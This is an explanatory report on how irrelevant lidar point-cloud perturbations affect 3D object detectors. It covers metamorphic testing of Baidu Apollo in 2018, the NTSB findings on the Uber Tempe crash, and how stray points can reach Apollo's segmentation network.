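# Robustness of Lidar-Based Object Detection to Irrelevant Point-Cloud Perturbations

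## What lidar detectors do and how a missed object is counted

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving vehicles carry a lidar sensor on the roof, and a program called the detector uses its measurements to list the cars, pedestrians and cyclists nearby. The software that plans the route and controls the brakes relies on that list. Rain, dust, insects and sensor noise all add stray points to a scan, but a stray point beside a building forty metres away should not stop the detector from finding a pedestrian in front of the car. In a 2018 test of Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, such points sometimes made road users disappear from the list. How serious this is depends on the information available to the detector and on how testers define a missed object.

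### From laser pulses to labelled boxes

A lidar sends out a pulse, times the echo and works out the distance from the delay. Velodyne's *HDL-64E High Definition LiDAR Sensor* (2018), the data sheet for a widely used rotating model, lists the contents of each data packet: distance, reflection intensity, rotation angle and a time stamp. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller mounted this model on the car they used to record KITTI, a collection of German street scenes that became a standard test for detectors. The lidar's 64 beams rotate ten times a second, cover 360 degrees horizontally and 26.8 degrees vertically, and reach 120 metres.

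A lidar records each turn as a table with a row for each beam and a column for each firing (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*). Trigonometry converts the distance and two angles in each cell into x, y and z coordinates. The result is a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a reflected intensity, and one full sweep is called a frame. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, report 100,000 to 120,000 points per frame for KITTI. The sensor's nominal output of 1.3 million points a second would give 130,000 per frame, but some pulses presumably go into the sky and never return.

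The detector draws boxes in this point cloud. Each box has a centre, a length, a width, a height, a heading, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers sort detectors into three families by how they process the points.

Grid-based detectors first sort the points into cells, which may be small cubes (voxels) or columns of unlimited height (pillars). The pipeline usually ends in a flat grid seen from above (a bird's-eye-view grid), on which a neural network detects objects much as it would in a photograph. The pillar-based detector in *PointPillars* (Lang and colleagues, 2019) processes 62 frames a second, about six times the KITTI sensor's frame rate. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid-based detectors have mostly outperformed the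 other families on the demanding benchmarks.

Point-based detectors keep a sample of the original points instead of using a grid. They collect the neighbours of each sampled point within a set radius and predict boxes from these neighbourhoods. This preserves fine details of shape, but the usual sampling method is slow.

Hybrid detectors use both a grid and individual points, commonly by proposing boxes from the grid and then refining them with the points. Mao and colleagues find hybrids more accurate but slower than purely voxel-based detectors, whereas a later survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), credits them with greater accuracy and efficiency. A gain in speed is plausible compared with point-based detectors but less plausible compared with grid-based ones.

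Detectors in every family take the whole frame as input, and their general design does not guarantee that a predicted box depends only on the points inside it.

### Which changes are irrelevant

An irrelevant perturbation is a change to points that neither belong to an object nor hide it, so that the detector should still find the object. To make this exact, take a frame, an object in it, and a changed copy of the frame. The change is irrelevant to that object if two conditions hold:

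1. Every point that the laser returned from the object is still there, with the same position and intensity, and no added or moved point lies inside the object's box.
2. No added or moved point lies in front of the object, on a line along which a beam from the sensor reached it.

Whether a perturbation is irrelevant therefore depends on the object being detected. A few points added near the bumper of a parked car may disturb detection of that car but are irrelevant to detecting a cyclist across the road.

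The second condition is easy to overlook. If a raindrop hangs five metres from the sensor, in front of a pedestrian, the pulse that hits it may return an echo from the drop and none from the pedestrian. If the sensor keeps one echo per pulse, the drop's point replaces one of the pedestrian's. Velodyne also offers a dual-return mode, which raises the output from about 1.3 to about 2.2 million points a second and in which both echoes of a partly blocked pulse can appear. A tester who adds the drop in software but keeps the pedestrian's point behind it has therefore created a frame that the sensor could not have recorded in single-return mode. If dense spray removes most of the pedestrian's points, a miss is weaker evidence against the detector, because it had few points from which to detect the pedestrian.

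Papers often describe stray points as lying "outside", which can mean any of the following:

- *Outside the mapped road area.* The region of interest (ROI) is the area, usually road and junctions taken from a map, in which the software must report objects. A point outside it can still be two metres from a pedestrian at the kerb. On a bend, the straight line from the sensor to a pedestrian may even cross the verge, so that a raindrop outside the ROI hangs right in front of them.
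- *Outside the object's box.* This says only that the point is not within the cuboid round the object. A point ten centimetres from a pedestrian's shoulder qualifies, and so does one in the line of sight.
- *Outside the detector's range.* The software, or the rules by which testers score it, stops at some distance. For nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives scoring limits of 50 metres for vehicles, 40 for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and 30 for traffic cones and barriers. A stray point at 45 metres is thus too far out for a pedestrian to count there, but not for a car.

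A point added beyond the range cannot block the lidar's view of an object within it, so it is always irrelevant to the objects that count. A point added outside the mapped area or the box might still block an object inside, so the tester has to check the line of sight.

Whether a perturbation is irrelevant also depends on what the tester does to the points. Adding a point far from every object leaves all the evidence for those objects in place. Moving or deleting points across a whole frame usually changes that evidence, because some of the points belong to objects. Pham and colleagues, for instance, shift points by at most two centimetres to imitate a lidar's ordinary inaccuracy, and in another test remove one point in 10,000. Both changes are tiny, but neither is strictly irrelevant, because both can affect a pedestrian's own points.

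A detector that withstands one kind of change to the point cloud may fail under another. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked detectors with changes optimised to harm detection, and measured the relative fall in average precision, a summary score for accuracy. For cars in nuScenes, PointPillars lost 85.4% of its score when the attack added points and 10.0% when it shifted them. CenterPoint, which uses voxels, lost 3.9% when points were added and 65.5% when they were shifted. The attacks targeted the objects themselves, so these figures do not predict the effect of random stray points, but they are a good reason not to treat a test of moved points as evidence about added ones.

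### Recall, precision and overlap

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn round the real objects. A detector's box that matches a real object is a true positive (TP). A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

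Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its predicted boxes that are correct. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats recall as more critical than precision for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing a real person is more dangerous than detecting one who isn't there.

Whether an object counts as found depends on how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes 0. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the rules for boxes in camera images, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* specifies that the 3D benchmark measures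 the overlap of 3D boxes, and lidar papers such as *CenterNet3D* (2020) apply the same thresholds, 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. Each object can be found only once, and *Combining LiDAR Space Clustering and Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2017) notes that a second box on the same pedestrian counts as a false positive.

The thresholds are stricter on small objects than they look. If a detector gets the size and height of a pedestrian's 60-centimetre-square box exactly right but places it 12 centimetres off along both sides, the IoU is 0.47 and the pedestrian counts as missed. A car's box 3.9 metres long can be off by nearly 70 centimetres along its length before the IoU falls below 0.7. *nuScenes* (2019) avoids IoU for this reason and accepts a match when the two centres lie within a set distance on the ground. So "the detector lost the pedestrian" can mean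 that it produced no box, or that it put the box slightly in the wrong place.

An object can also count as missed because its box came out with too little confidence. Software discards boxes below a confidence cut-off, which varies between papers. The bicycle study reports its counts at 0.3, while Chandorkar and colleagues treat an object as lost when its confidence drops below 0.15. When they raised their cut-off to 0.25, the average success rate of the point-adding attack rose from 49.8% to 56.2%, with the same detectors and attack.

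Average precision (AP) gets round the choice of a single cut-off. As the cut-off falls, the detector reports more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually sinks. AP summarises precision over all levels of recall:

AP = (1/|R|) × Σ P(r), summed over the recall levels r in R

Here P(r) is the best precision that the detector reaches at recall r or higher, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. KITTI originally used eleven recall levels, starting at zero. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that a single correct box was enough for an AP of 1/11, about 9%, under this scheme. In October 2019 KITTI moved to 40 levels that exclude zero, which makes older and newer scores hard to compare.

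AP also has a weakness as a measure of safety. Mao and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian five metres ahead can lower AP about as much as missing one at the edge of the range, though the nearer miss is far more dangerous.

### Why pedestrians sit closer to the limit

A pedestrian returns few points, and the number falls with the square of the distance. The KITTI sensor's figures allow a rough estimate. Geiger and colleagues quote an angular resolution of 0.09 degrees, but 1.3 million points a second, spread over 64 beams and ten turns, works out at about 0.18 degrees between neighbouring points on a beam. If the beams were evenly spaced they would lie about 0.43 degrees apart. Treat the pedestrian as an upright rectangle, half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall, and assume that every pulse returns:

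| Object | Distance | Points, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 m | 370 |
| Pedestrian | 40 m | 23 |
| Car from behind | 40 m | 65 |
| Car from the side | 40 m | 160 |

At 40 metres, the detector has about two dozen points with which to find a person, distinguish them from a post or a bush, and place the box to within 10 to 20 centimetres. Many such detections will have a confidence only slightly above the cut-off, and a small disturbance can push it below. A car at the same distance returns several times as many points, and its box can be further off and still count as correct. This is a reason to expect pedestrians to be missed first, but experiments may not show this for every detector. A network may have been trained on far more cars than pedestrians, or may give its highest scores to only one class.

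### Lost recall and lost consistency

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 80 of them. The tester adds irrelevant noise and runs the test again. This time the detector misses six of those 80 and finds two pedestrians that it missed the first time.

| | Found with noise | Missed with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the clean frames | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Missed in the clean frames | 2 | 18 | 20 |
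| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Recall falls 4 percentage points, from 80% to 76%, but 6 of the 80 objects detected earlier, or 7.5%, are now missed. With 20 false boxes in both runs, precision barely changes, going from 80% to 79.2%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Recall measures how many pedestrians the detector finds under each condition, so new detections can offset lost ones. The 7.5% measures inconsistency, meaning how often a change that should not matter removed a detection. If the noise had made the detector lose six pedestrians and find six others it had previously missed, recall would have stayed at exactly 80%, and a benchmark that reports only recall or AP would have shown no effect.

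Chandorkar and colleagues exclude from the denominator objects that the detector had already missed on clean data, because attributing those misses to the attack inflates its success rate. In the example, the noise caused six of the 24 misses among 100 pedestrians, so blaming it for all 24 would give a rate of 24% and count four times as many losses as it caused.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

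So far the tester has known where the 100 pedestrians are. Somebody had to mark them by hand, and a lidar produces frames far faster than people can mark them. KITTI's 3D benchmark has 7,481 training frames and 7,518 test frames, which together equal about 25 minutes of output at ten frames a second. In nuScenes, people annotated two frames for each second of driving. For most recordings, nobody has a list of correct boxes to compare with the detector's output. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, meaning that there is no easy way to know the right output for a given input.

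Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing outputs with one another. For example, few people know their weight to the nearest hundred grams, so a single reading cannot show whether a bathroom scale works. But if you weigh yourself, then do it again holding a two-kilogram bag of flour, the second reading should be two kilograms higher. If it is five kilograms higher, the scale is faulty, even though you still don't know your true weight. However, a scale that always reads three kilograms too high would pass this test.

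The rule about the flour is a metamorphic relation, a rule on how outputs must relate when the tester changes an input in a known way. The original input is the source test and the changed one the follow-up test. For a lidar detector, the source test can be any recorded frame, and the follow-up test the same frame with an irrelevant perturbation. The relation is then

O ⊆ O′

where O is the set of objects that the detector finds in the source frame and O′ the set it finds in the follow-up frame. Every object in the first set must turn up again in the second, and extra objects are allowed. The tester needs no hand-drawn boxes, only a rule for deciding when two boxes from different runs are the same object, and can therefore run the check on as many frames as the computer has time for.

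Applied to the 100 pedestrians, this test would catch the six who vanished. It would miss the 18 whom the detector overlooked both times, because their result did not change. It can also raise a false alarm if the box that disappears never contained a real object, since losing that box is an improvement.

The usual summary is the violation rate, the share of source and follow-up pairs that break the relation. It counts pairs of frames rather than pedestrians, so it depends on how the losses are spread across frames. If the 100 pedestrians appear in 50 frames, two in each, the violation rate is 12% when the six losses occur in six different frames and 6% when they occur in three. A tester who compares only the number of objects in O and O′ will get a lower rate whenever a frame loses one pedestrian and gains another.

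## The 2018 test of Baidu Apollo with random points outside the road area

In early 2018, Zhou and Sun tested Apollo by scattering 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the mapped road area in recorded lidar frames (*Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, 2019). They ran Apollo's lidar software with and without the extra points and compared only the number of obstacles it reported. The software reported fewer obstacles in 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% of the changed frames, respectively. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points added less than 1%.

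Other researchers had already run consistency tests on driving software, but on easier targets. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Columbia University had altered the light and weather in camera images and checked how the steering angles of three neural networks from a competition changed. Apollo, by contrast, drove Baidu's own vehicles, and Baidu told users that they could build self-driving cars with it.

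### The parts of Apollo under test

Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the specification on which the test rests, divides the lidar software into five steps:

1. The ROI filter looks up the drivable road and the junctions on a high-definition map and removes background objects outside them, such as buildings and trees.
2. A convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for grids such as images, groups the remaining points into obstacles.
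3. The box builder draws a box round each obstacle.
4. The tracker follows the obstacles from one frame to the next.
5. A last step smooths each obstacle's class over time, so that its label does not flip from frame to frame.

Zhou and Sun tested the first three steps, which they considered the most fundamental. They left out the tracker, the smoothing, Apollo's radar and the software that merges radar with lidar. An obstacle that disappears in their test is therefore lost in one frame from one sensor. The tracker might have kept it until the next frame, which arrives a tenth of a second later, after a car at 45 miles an hour has moved two metres. A tracker helps much less if the obstacle stays lost for many frames in a row, and a test on single frames cannot measure how often that happens.

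The result is surprising because of the filter. If the filter removes every point outside the ROI, the neural network receives the same input in both runs and should detect the same obstacles. When an obstacle goes missing, either some outside points reached the network, which one of Apollo's settings allows, or the software produced different outputs from the same input.

### How the test worked

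The frames came from a demonstration file of 8.93 gigabytes on Apollo's open data site. Baidu's engineers had recorded it on the morning of 6 September 2017 with the HDL-64E, the same Velodyne model that KITTI used. For each of three series, Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random and did the following with every frame:

1. They ran the software on the original frame and noted the ROI and the set of detected obstacles, O.
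2. They scattered n extra points at random through the space outside the ROI, with n set to 10, 100 or 1,000 for the whole series. Each point got a random height between the lowest and the highest point of the frame, and they generated its reflected intensity in a similar way.
3. They ran the software on the changed frame and noted the new set, O′.
4. They counted a violation if O held more obstacles than O′.

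This made 6,000 runs. The method combines metamorphic testing with fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large amounts of random input and waits for it to crash. Fuzzing alone would not have revealed an overlooked pedestrian, because the detector does not crash when it misses one. The method therefore used the relation O ⊆ O′ to check the detector's output.

They justified the relation with the example that an insect 100 metres away, outside the ROI, should not make the software miss a pedestrian right in front of the car. The extra points represented airborne particles, such as insects or dust, or sensor noise. But they did not use a model of insects, dust or noise to generate the points, and they placed them without considering the directions in which the laser fires. The violation rates describe what happens when such points are present, but don't measure how often a car encounters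 them on the road.

Nearly all the added points were irrelevant in the strict sense, because a random point outside the road area seldom lies directly between the sensor and a pedestrian. Where one did, the detector still received all the pedestrian's original points, because the test left every original point in place.

### Violation rates, lost road users and Baidu's reply

The intervals in this table are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a range for the true rate from an observed share. They were calculated for this report from the published counts.

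| Added points | Violations in 1,000 pairs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% | 30.6% to 36.5% |

The intervals do not overlap, so chance in the choice of frames probably does not explain the rise. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the frames were independent. All the frames came from one recording, in which a car waiting at a junction may stay in the same place for hundreds of frames. If 1,000 frames gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, the first interval would run from 0.9% to 8.0% and the last from 25% to 43%. Other streets, weather or traffic could change the rates even more.

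Violations occurred in all four of Apollo's obstacle classes. The violation rate was highest for cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and "unknown" obstacles.

The number of objects per frame could explain this order, which is otherwise surprising because cars return more points than pedestrians and should be harder to lose. The rates count frames, and a frame with many cars has many chances to lose one. Suppose that every car and every pedestrian has the same 1% risk of disappearing. In a frame with ten cars and one pedestrian, the chance of losing at least one car is 9.6%, and the chance of losing the pedestrian is 1%. Cars would then appear almost ten times as fragile as pedestrians despite having the same risk. A proper comparison would divide the number of objects lost in each class by the number that the software had found in the original frames.

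Zhou and Sun illustrate two failures. In one, Apollo stopped detecting three cars inside the ROI after the testers added 1,000 points outside it. In the other, ten added points were enough to make Apollo miss a pedestrian.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to the Apollo team on 10 March 2018, as issue 3341 on the project's public bug list. The team replied on 19 March that "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means retraining them on altered copies of existing frames. Zhou and Sun took this as confirmation of the error. The team did concede that obstacles can disappear in this way, but it gave no cause and no estimate of how often this happens. The suggested remedy is a small clue to the cause, because retraining the network to handle outside points makes sense only if those points can reach it.

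### What a fall in the count means

The testers interpreted the first rate as a 2.7% probability that ten random points make the car fail to detect an obstacle, but this interpretation relies on several assumptions.

Comparing obstacle counts misses a lost obstacle when a new box makes up for it. Zhou and Sun knew this and chose the count because it was easier to program. A fall in the count always means that the relation O ⊆ O′ is broken, so their rates may understate how often this happens but cannot overstate it.

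The violation figures can still overstate the harm done by stray points. The testers ran each original and each changed frame once, and they do not report running any unchanged frame twice as a control. Neural-network software does not always give identical output for identical input, and later experiments have measured this run-to-run variation in lidar detectors. If Apollo's obstacle count sometimes drops between two runs on an unchanged frame, some of the violations were not caused by the added points. The testers' article includes an example of how a consistency test can mislead about causes. Researchers rotated the simulated surroundings of a drone and found that it had trouble landing in some orientations. The cause was a shadow that fell on the landing pad because they had rotated everything except the sun.

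The three series partly make up for the missing control. Run-to-run variation should be about the same however many points the tester adds, so it cannot account for much more than the lowest of the three rates. Even at the top of the first interval, 3.9%, it would explain only about 39 of the 335 violations with 1,000 points. The added points must have caused most of the rest. With ten points, they may have caused anywhere from none to all 27 of the violations. This is a problem because readers remember the claim about ten points and a lost pedestrian. Running each frame of that pair twenty times would have been an easy way to check whether the pedestrian disappeared every time.

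The count can also fall without the software missing a road user. If two pedestrians walk side by side and the network groups their points into one obstacle instead of two, the count falls by one, but the car still has a box to avoid. The lost box may also have been a false positive. In the results by class, a pedestrian relabeled as "unknown" looks like a lost pedestrian, although the total is unchanged. Some of these cases are more worrying than others, but counts alone don't show which occurred.

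The testers explain their relation in terms of particles far from the ROI, but the relation requires only that the points lie outside it, however close to its edge. If the points were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 120 metres, the sensor's reach, about one in 580 would land within five metres of any given obstacle. With ten points and ten obstacles, roughly one frame in six would have an added point that close to an obstacle, though fewer if the obstacles are in the middle of a wide road. This is well above the 2.7% violation rate in the first series, so points just beside the road could have caused all of those violations, and the insect 100 metres away could be harmless. Checking this would require the positions of the added points and the lost obstacles, which the published results do not include.

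### How the rate grows with the number of points

A hundred times as many points produced only about twelve times as many violations. To see how much the growth falls short, suppose that every added point has the same small chance q of causing a violation, whatever the other points do. The violation rate with n points is then

p(n) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If p(10) is 2.7%, the assumption implies rates of 24% at 100 points and 94% at 1,000, but the observed rates were 12.1% and 33.5%. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because even a true rate of 1.9% at ten points would imply 17% and 85%. Some part of the assumption must be wrong, and there are several possibilities.

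One possible explanation is that run-to-run variation causes some violations even without added points. In that case, 2.7% overstates the effect of ten points, and scaling it up exaggerates the prediction. A baseline rate of 1.6% would bring the first two rates into line, but the prediction for 1,000 points would still be 68%, twice the observed rate. Even the most favourable ends of the first two intervals give about 55%, so a baseline alone does not explain the discrepancy.

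Another possible explanation is that only some frames contain borderline detections. Many obstacles have so many points and such high confidence that adding points outside the road area will not remove them, while others are only just above the cut-off. If a third of the frames contain a borderline obstacle, the violation rate will level off near a third, however many points the tester adds. If 34% of frames are vulnerable and each point has a 0.44% chance of causing a violation in a vulnerable frame, the formula reproduces the rates for 100 and 1,000 points and gives 1.5% for ten, somewhat below the observed 2.7%. A floor of about 1.4% could explain the difference, as could variation among the borderline detections, with the weakest being lost first.

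The flattening may also be partly an effect of counting. A frame that loses one obstacle and gains another passes the test, and such frames become more common as the number of points grows. Suppose that the numbers of obstacles created and removed by the added points vary at random around the same average, which grows in proportion to the number of points. The count can then fall in at most half of all frames. Starting from 2.7%, this assumption gives 19% and 41%, much closer to the observed rates than 24% and 94%.

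| Assumption | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.7% | 12.1% | 33.5% |
| Each point acts independently | 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
| Independent points and a floor of 1.6% | 2.7% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Only 34% of frames are vulnerable | 1.5% | 12.1% | 33.5% |
| Obstacles appear as often as they vanish | 2.7% | 19% | 41% |

Three rates are not enough to distinguish between the last two rows, or mixtures of them, though the two rows imply very different losses. If only some frames are vulnerable and no new obstacles appear, about a third of the frames lost an obstacle at 1,000 points. If obstacles appear as often as they vanish, about 94% of the frames lost at least one, and the count hid most of the losses. Matching the boxes one by one, as the relation O ⊆ O′ requires, would have shown which was closer to the truth. Scattering many different sets of points over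 the same frame would also have helped, because the same few obstacles should keep disappearing if the stock of vulnerable ones is limited.

The rates rule out simple extrapolation, such as dividing the 2.7% for ten points by ten and multiplying the result by the number of raindrops in a storm.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

Eight days after the bug report, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun open their article with her death. They note that the Uber car carried the same type of Velodyne lidar as Apollo, and ask whether software could misread such a sensor's data so badly that a car fails to detect a pedestrian. Based on the Apollo test, they answer yes. Readers could easily take this as an explanation of the crash, but Zhou and Sun do not claim to have one. They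 say that they had no access to Uber's system and that their question stands whatever the investigation finds.

The investigation found a different failure. By 24 May 2018 the Arizona radio station KJZZ, in KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018), could report that the car had detected the victim six seconds before impact. The full account came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

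| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere, static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Static and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
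| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 5.2 seconds the car was still about 100 metres away, so the lidar detected her close to the limit of its range. The problem began in the software, which discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed her class and so could not detect that she was moving across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay put. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

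The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. At 43 miles an hour, the car needed at least 26 metres to stop with the hardest braking the system could use. It did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to avoid overreacting to false alarms, and after the pause the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was supposed to intervene in emergencies, had been looking down towards her mobile phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

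Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The company told the NTSB that this version classified her correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own simulation result, and the new version contained other changes too. If the result is right, the sensors had recorded enough data for the software to brake in time to save her.

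So the crash does not support the idea that stray points made a pedestrian disappear. The investigators did not test whether a few more or fewer points would have altered her changing classification, but they could explain the outcome without stray points. The sequence is still relevant to the Apollo test, because a check that only counts obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Uber's system had an obstacle on its list throughout the last five seconds. A check on classes would have flagged several changes within four seconds, and those changes caused the software's error.

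### Whether the result holds for newer versions of Apollo

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a current version of Apollo, which has changed a good deal since 2018. Apollo's *Lidar Perception*, which describes a later version, lists PointPillars as the detector instead of the segmentation network that Zhou and Sun tested. The two networks differ in design and training, so the 2018 rates are not evidence that the newer one would do better or worse.

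Later studies tested other aspects of Apollo. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, exposed Apollo to unexpected situations and used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the failures. This rate is not comparable to the 2.7% for ten stray points, because it counts failures in driving situations rather than pairs of lidar frames. Zhang, Towey and colleagues, in *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, brightened one region of a scene and found that Apollo's camera software identified obstacles inconsistently in both single images and sequences.

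The most similar study is *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024), which covers five lidar detectors, one of them from Apollo. It reports that removing as few as two points can noticeably reduce detection performance, and that the errors carry over into predictions of where other road users will go. This makes it plausible that lidar detectors, possibly including Apollo's, are still sensitive to tiny changes. But a removed point may have belonged to the object that the detector then misses, while the 2018 test left the points on objects unchanged.

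A direct repeat of the test may still be possible with the original type of detector. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, a set of third-party notes on the core algorithms of Apollo's perception code, lists four lidar detectors: segmentation by a convolutional network, PointPillars, MaskPillars and CenterPoint. If the notes are accurate, a tester could run the segmentation network and its successors on the same frames with the same added points.

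## How a point outside the region can change a detection inside it

The 2018 testers added points only outside the mapped road area, where Apollo has a filter to remove them, yet obstacles inside the area disappeared from Apollo's detections. According to Apollo's documentation, the neural network's input includes, by default, the points that the filter has marked as outside. This setting probably explains the result, but that has not been confirmed. Many other detectors work without a map and have no such filter, and stray points can affect distant detections in them in several other ways.

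### Which points reach Apollo's network

According to the running text of Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the filter covers 70 metres in each direction from the sensor with a flat grid of 25-centimetre cells and marks each cell as inside or outside the ROI. It then looks up the cell of every point and passes on a list of the inside points, and only these go to the network.

A settings table later in the same document contradicts this. The software computes the network's input from all points in the original cloud if `use_full_cloud` is true, which is the listed default, and from only the points inside the ROI if it is false. Under the default, the filter still limits the reported obstacles to those inside the ROI, but it doesn't keep points outside the ROI from affecting the network's input.

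The setting is easy to miss. *Lidar 数据处理*, a blog post that reproduces the document with a summary, describes all outside points as removed. So does *lidar apollo segmentation tvm nodes*, the documentation for a port of Apollo's network to Autoware, another open-source driving system. The port has no ROI filter, and its documentation warns that this may hurt performance. The port's developers presumably looked at the network's code, so their description is some evidence against the explanation, though they may have copied it from Apollo's document, which has almost the same wording.

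It is also unconfirmed whether the default was true in the version tested in 2018. Apollo's document gives no date or release, but its five steps have the same names as those in the specification the testers used, so it probably describes software of about the same age. However, a release's configuration file can differ from the documentation.

Anyone with a copy of the tested release could settle the question by running the same frames with the setting on and off. With the setting off, the added points would barely change the network's input. Any remaining violations would have to come from run-to-run variation or from the few added points that pass the filter at the road edge.

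A point just beyond the road edge can leak through the filter if it falls in a 25-centimetre cell marked as inside. A straight road across the whole filter grid has 280 metres of edge, and a strip 25 centimetres wide along that edge covers 70 square metres. If the added points were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 120 metres, at most one or two in 1,000 would land in that strip. This leak is therefore unlikely to explain the failures in a third of the frames.

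### One stray point in a grid cell

Apollo first sorts the points into a bird's-eye-view grid of 512 by 512 cells, and the network works on this grid rather than on the points themselves. The grid reaches 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, so each cell is about 23 centimetres wide. At most, 1,000 added points can fall in 0.4% of the 262,144 cells.

The true share was probably smaller, because points beyond the grid are discarded. Under the documented settings, the insect 100 metres away in the testers' example could not affect this network, even with the full cloud. If the added points lay evenly across the 120-metre circle, about a third of them, or roughly 320 of every 1,000, would fall on the grid and reach the network.

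Apollo describes each cell with eight numbers. Two of them, the angle and the distance of the cell's centre from the sensor, never change. The other six depend on the points in the cell. For example, take a cell at the roadside with four low points, at heights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 metres above the ground, each with an intensity of 0.1. Now add one stray point at a height of 3 metres with an intensity of 0.5:

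| Feature of the cell | Four low points | With the stray point |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum height | 0.2 m | 3.0 m |
| Intensity of the highest point | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean height | 0.15 m | 0.72 m |
| Mean intensity | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Number of points | 4 | 5 |
| Occupied | Yes | Yes |

The cell covers a patch of low kerb, but its maximum height is now that of a van. The mean height changes less when the cell holds more points. With 40 low points instead of four, it would rise only from 0.15 to 0.22 metres. The maximum would still rise just as much, because it depends only on the highest point. In an empty cell, the stray point would change all six numbers, including the one for occupancy.

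These changes affect a cell outside the road area, and the pedestrian usually stands in other cells. The one exception is a network cell that straddles the edge of the ROI, which can happen because the filter's cells are 25 centimetres wide and the network's about 23, so the two grids do not line up. Such a cell can contain both a stray point just outside the ROI and part of a pedestrian just inside it.

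### How convolutions carry the change across the grid

A convolutional layer recomputes each cell from a small neighbourhood, commonly the cell itself and its eight neighbours. After one such layer, a changed cell has affected the cells next to it. After two layers, it has affected cells two steps away. The area of the input that can influence one output cell is called the receptive field, and its width in cells is

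r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × d, summed over the layers

where k is the width of the neighbourhood in each layer, usually 3, and d is the spacing of the cells on which the layer works, measured in cells of the original grid.

The spacing gives the network its reach. Apollo's network has an encoder, which repeatedly reduces the resolution of the grid, and a decoder, which restores it. Each time the encoder halves the resolution, every later layer covers twice the distance. Apollo's document doesn't give the number of layers or their sizes, so the following table uses a hypothetical but ordinary encoder. It has ten layers with k = 3 and halves the resolution at the third, fifth, seventh and ninth layers.

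| Layers so far | Width of the field without halving | Width with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 cells, 1.2 m | 5 cells, 1.2 m |
| 4 | 9 cells, 2.1 m | 11 cells, 2.6 m |
| 6 | 13 cells, 3.0 m | 23 cells, 5.4 m |
| 8 | 17 cells, 4.0 m | 47 cells, 11 m |
| 10 | 21 cells, 4.9 m | 95 cells, 22 m |

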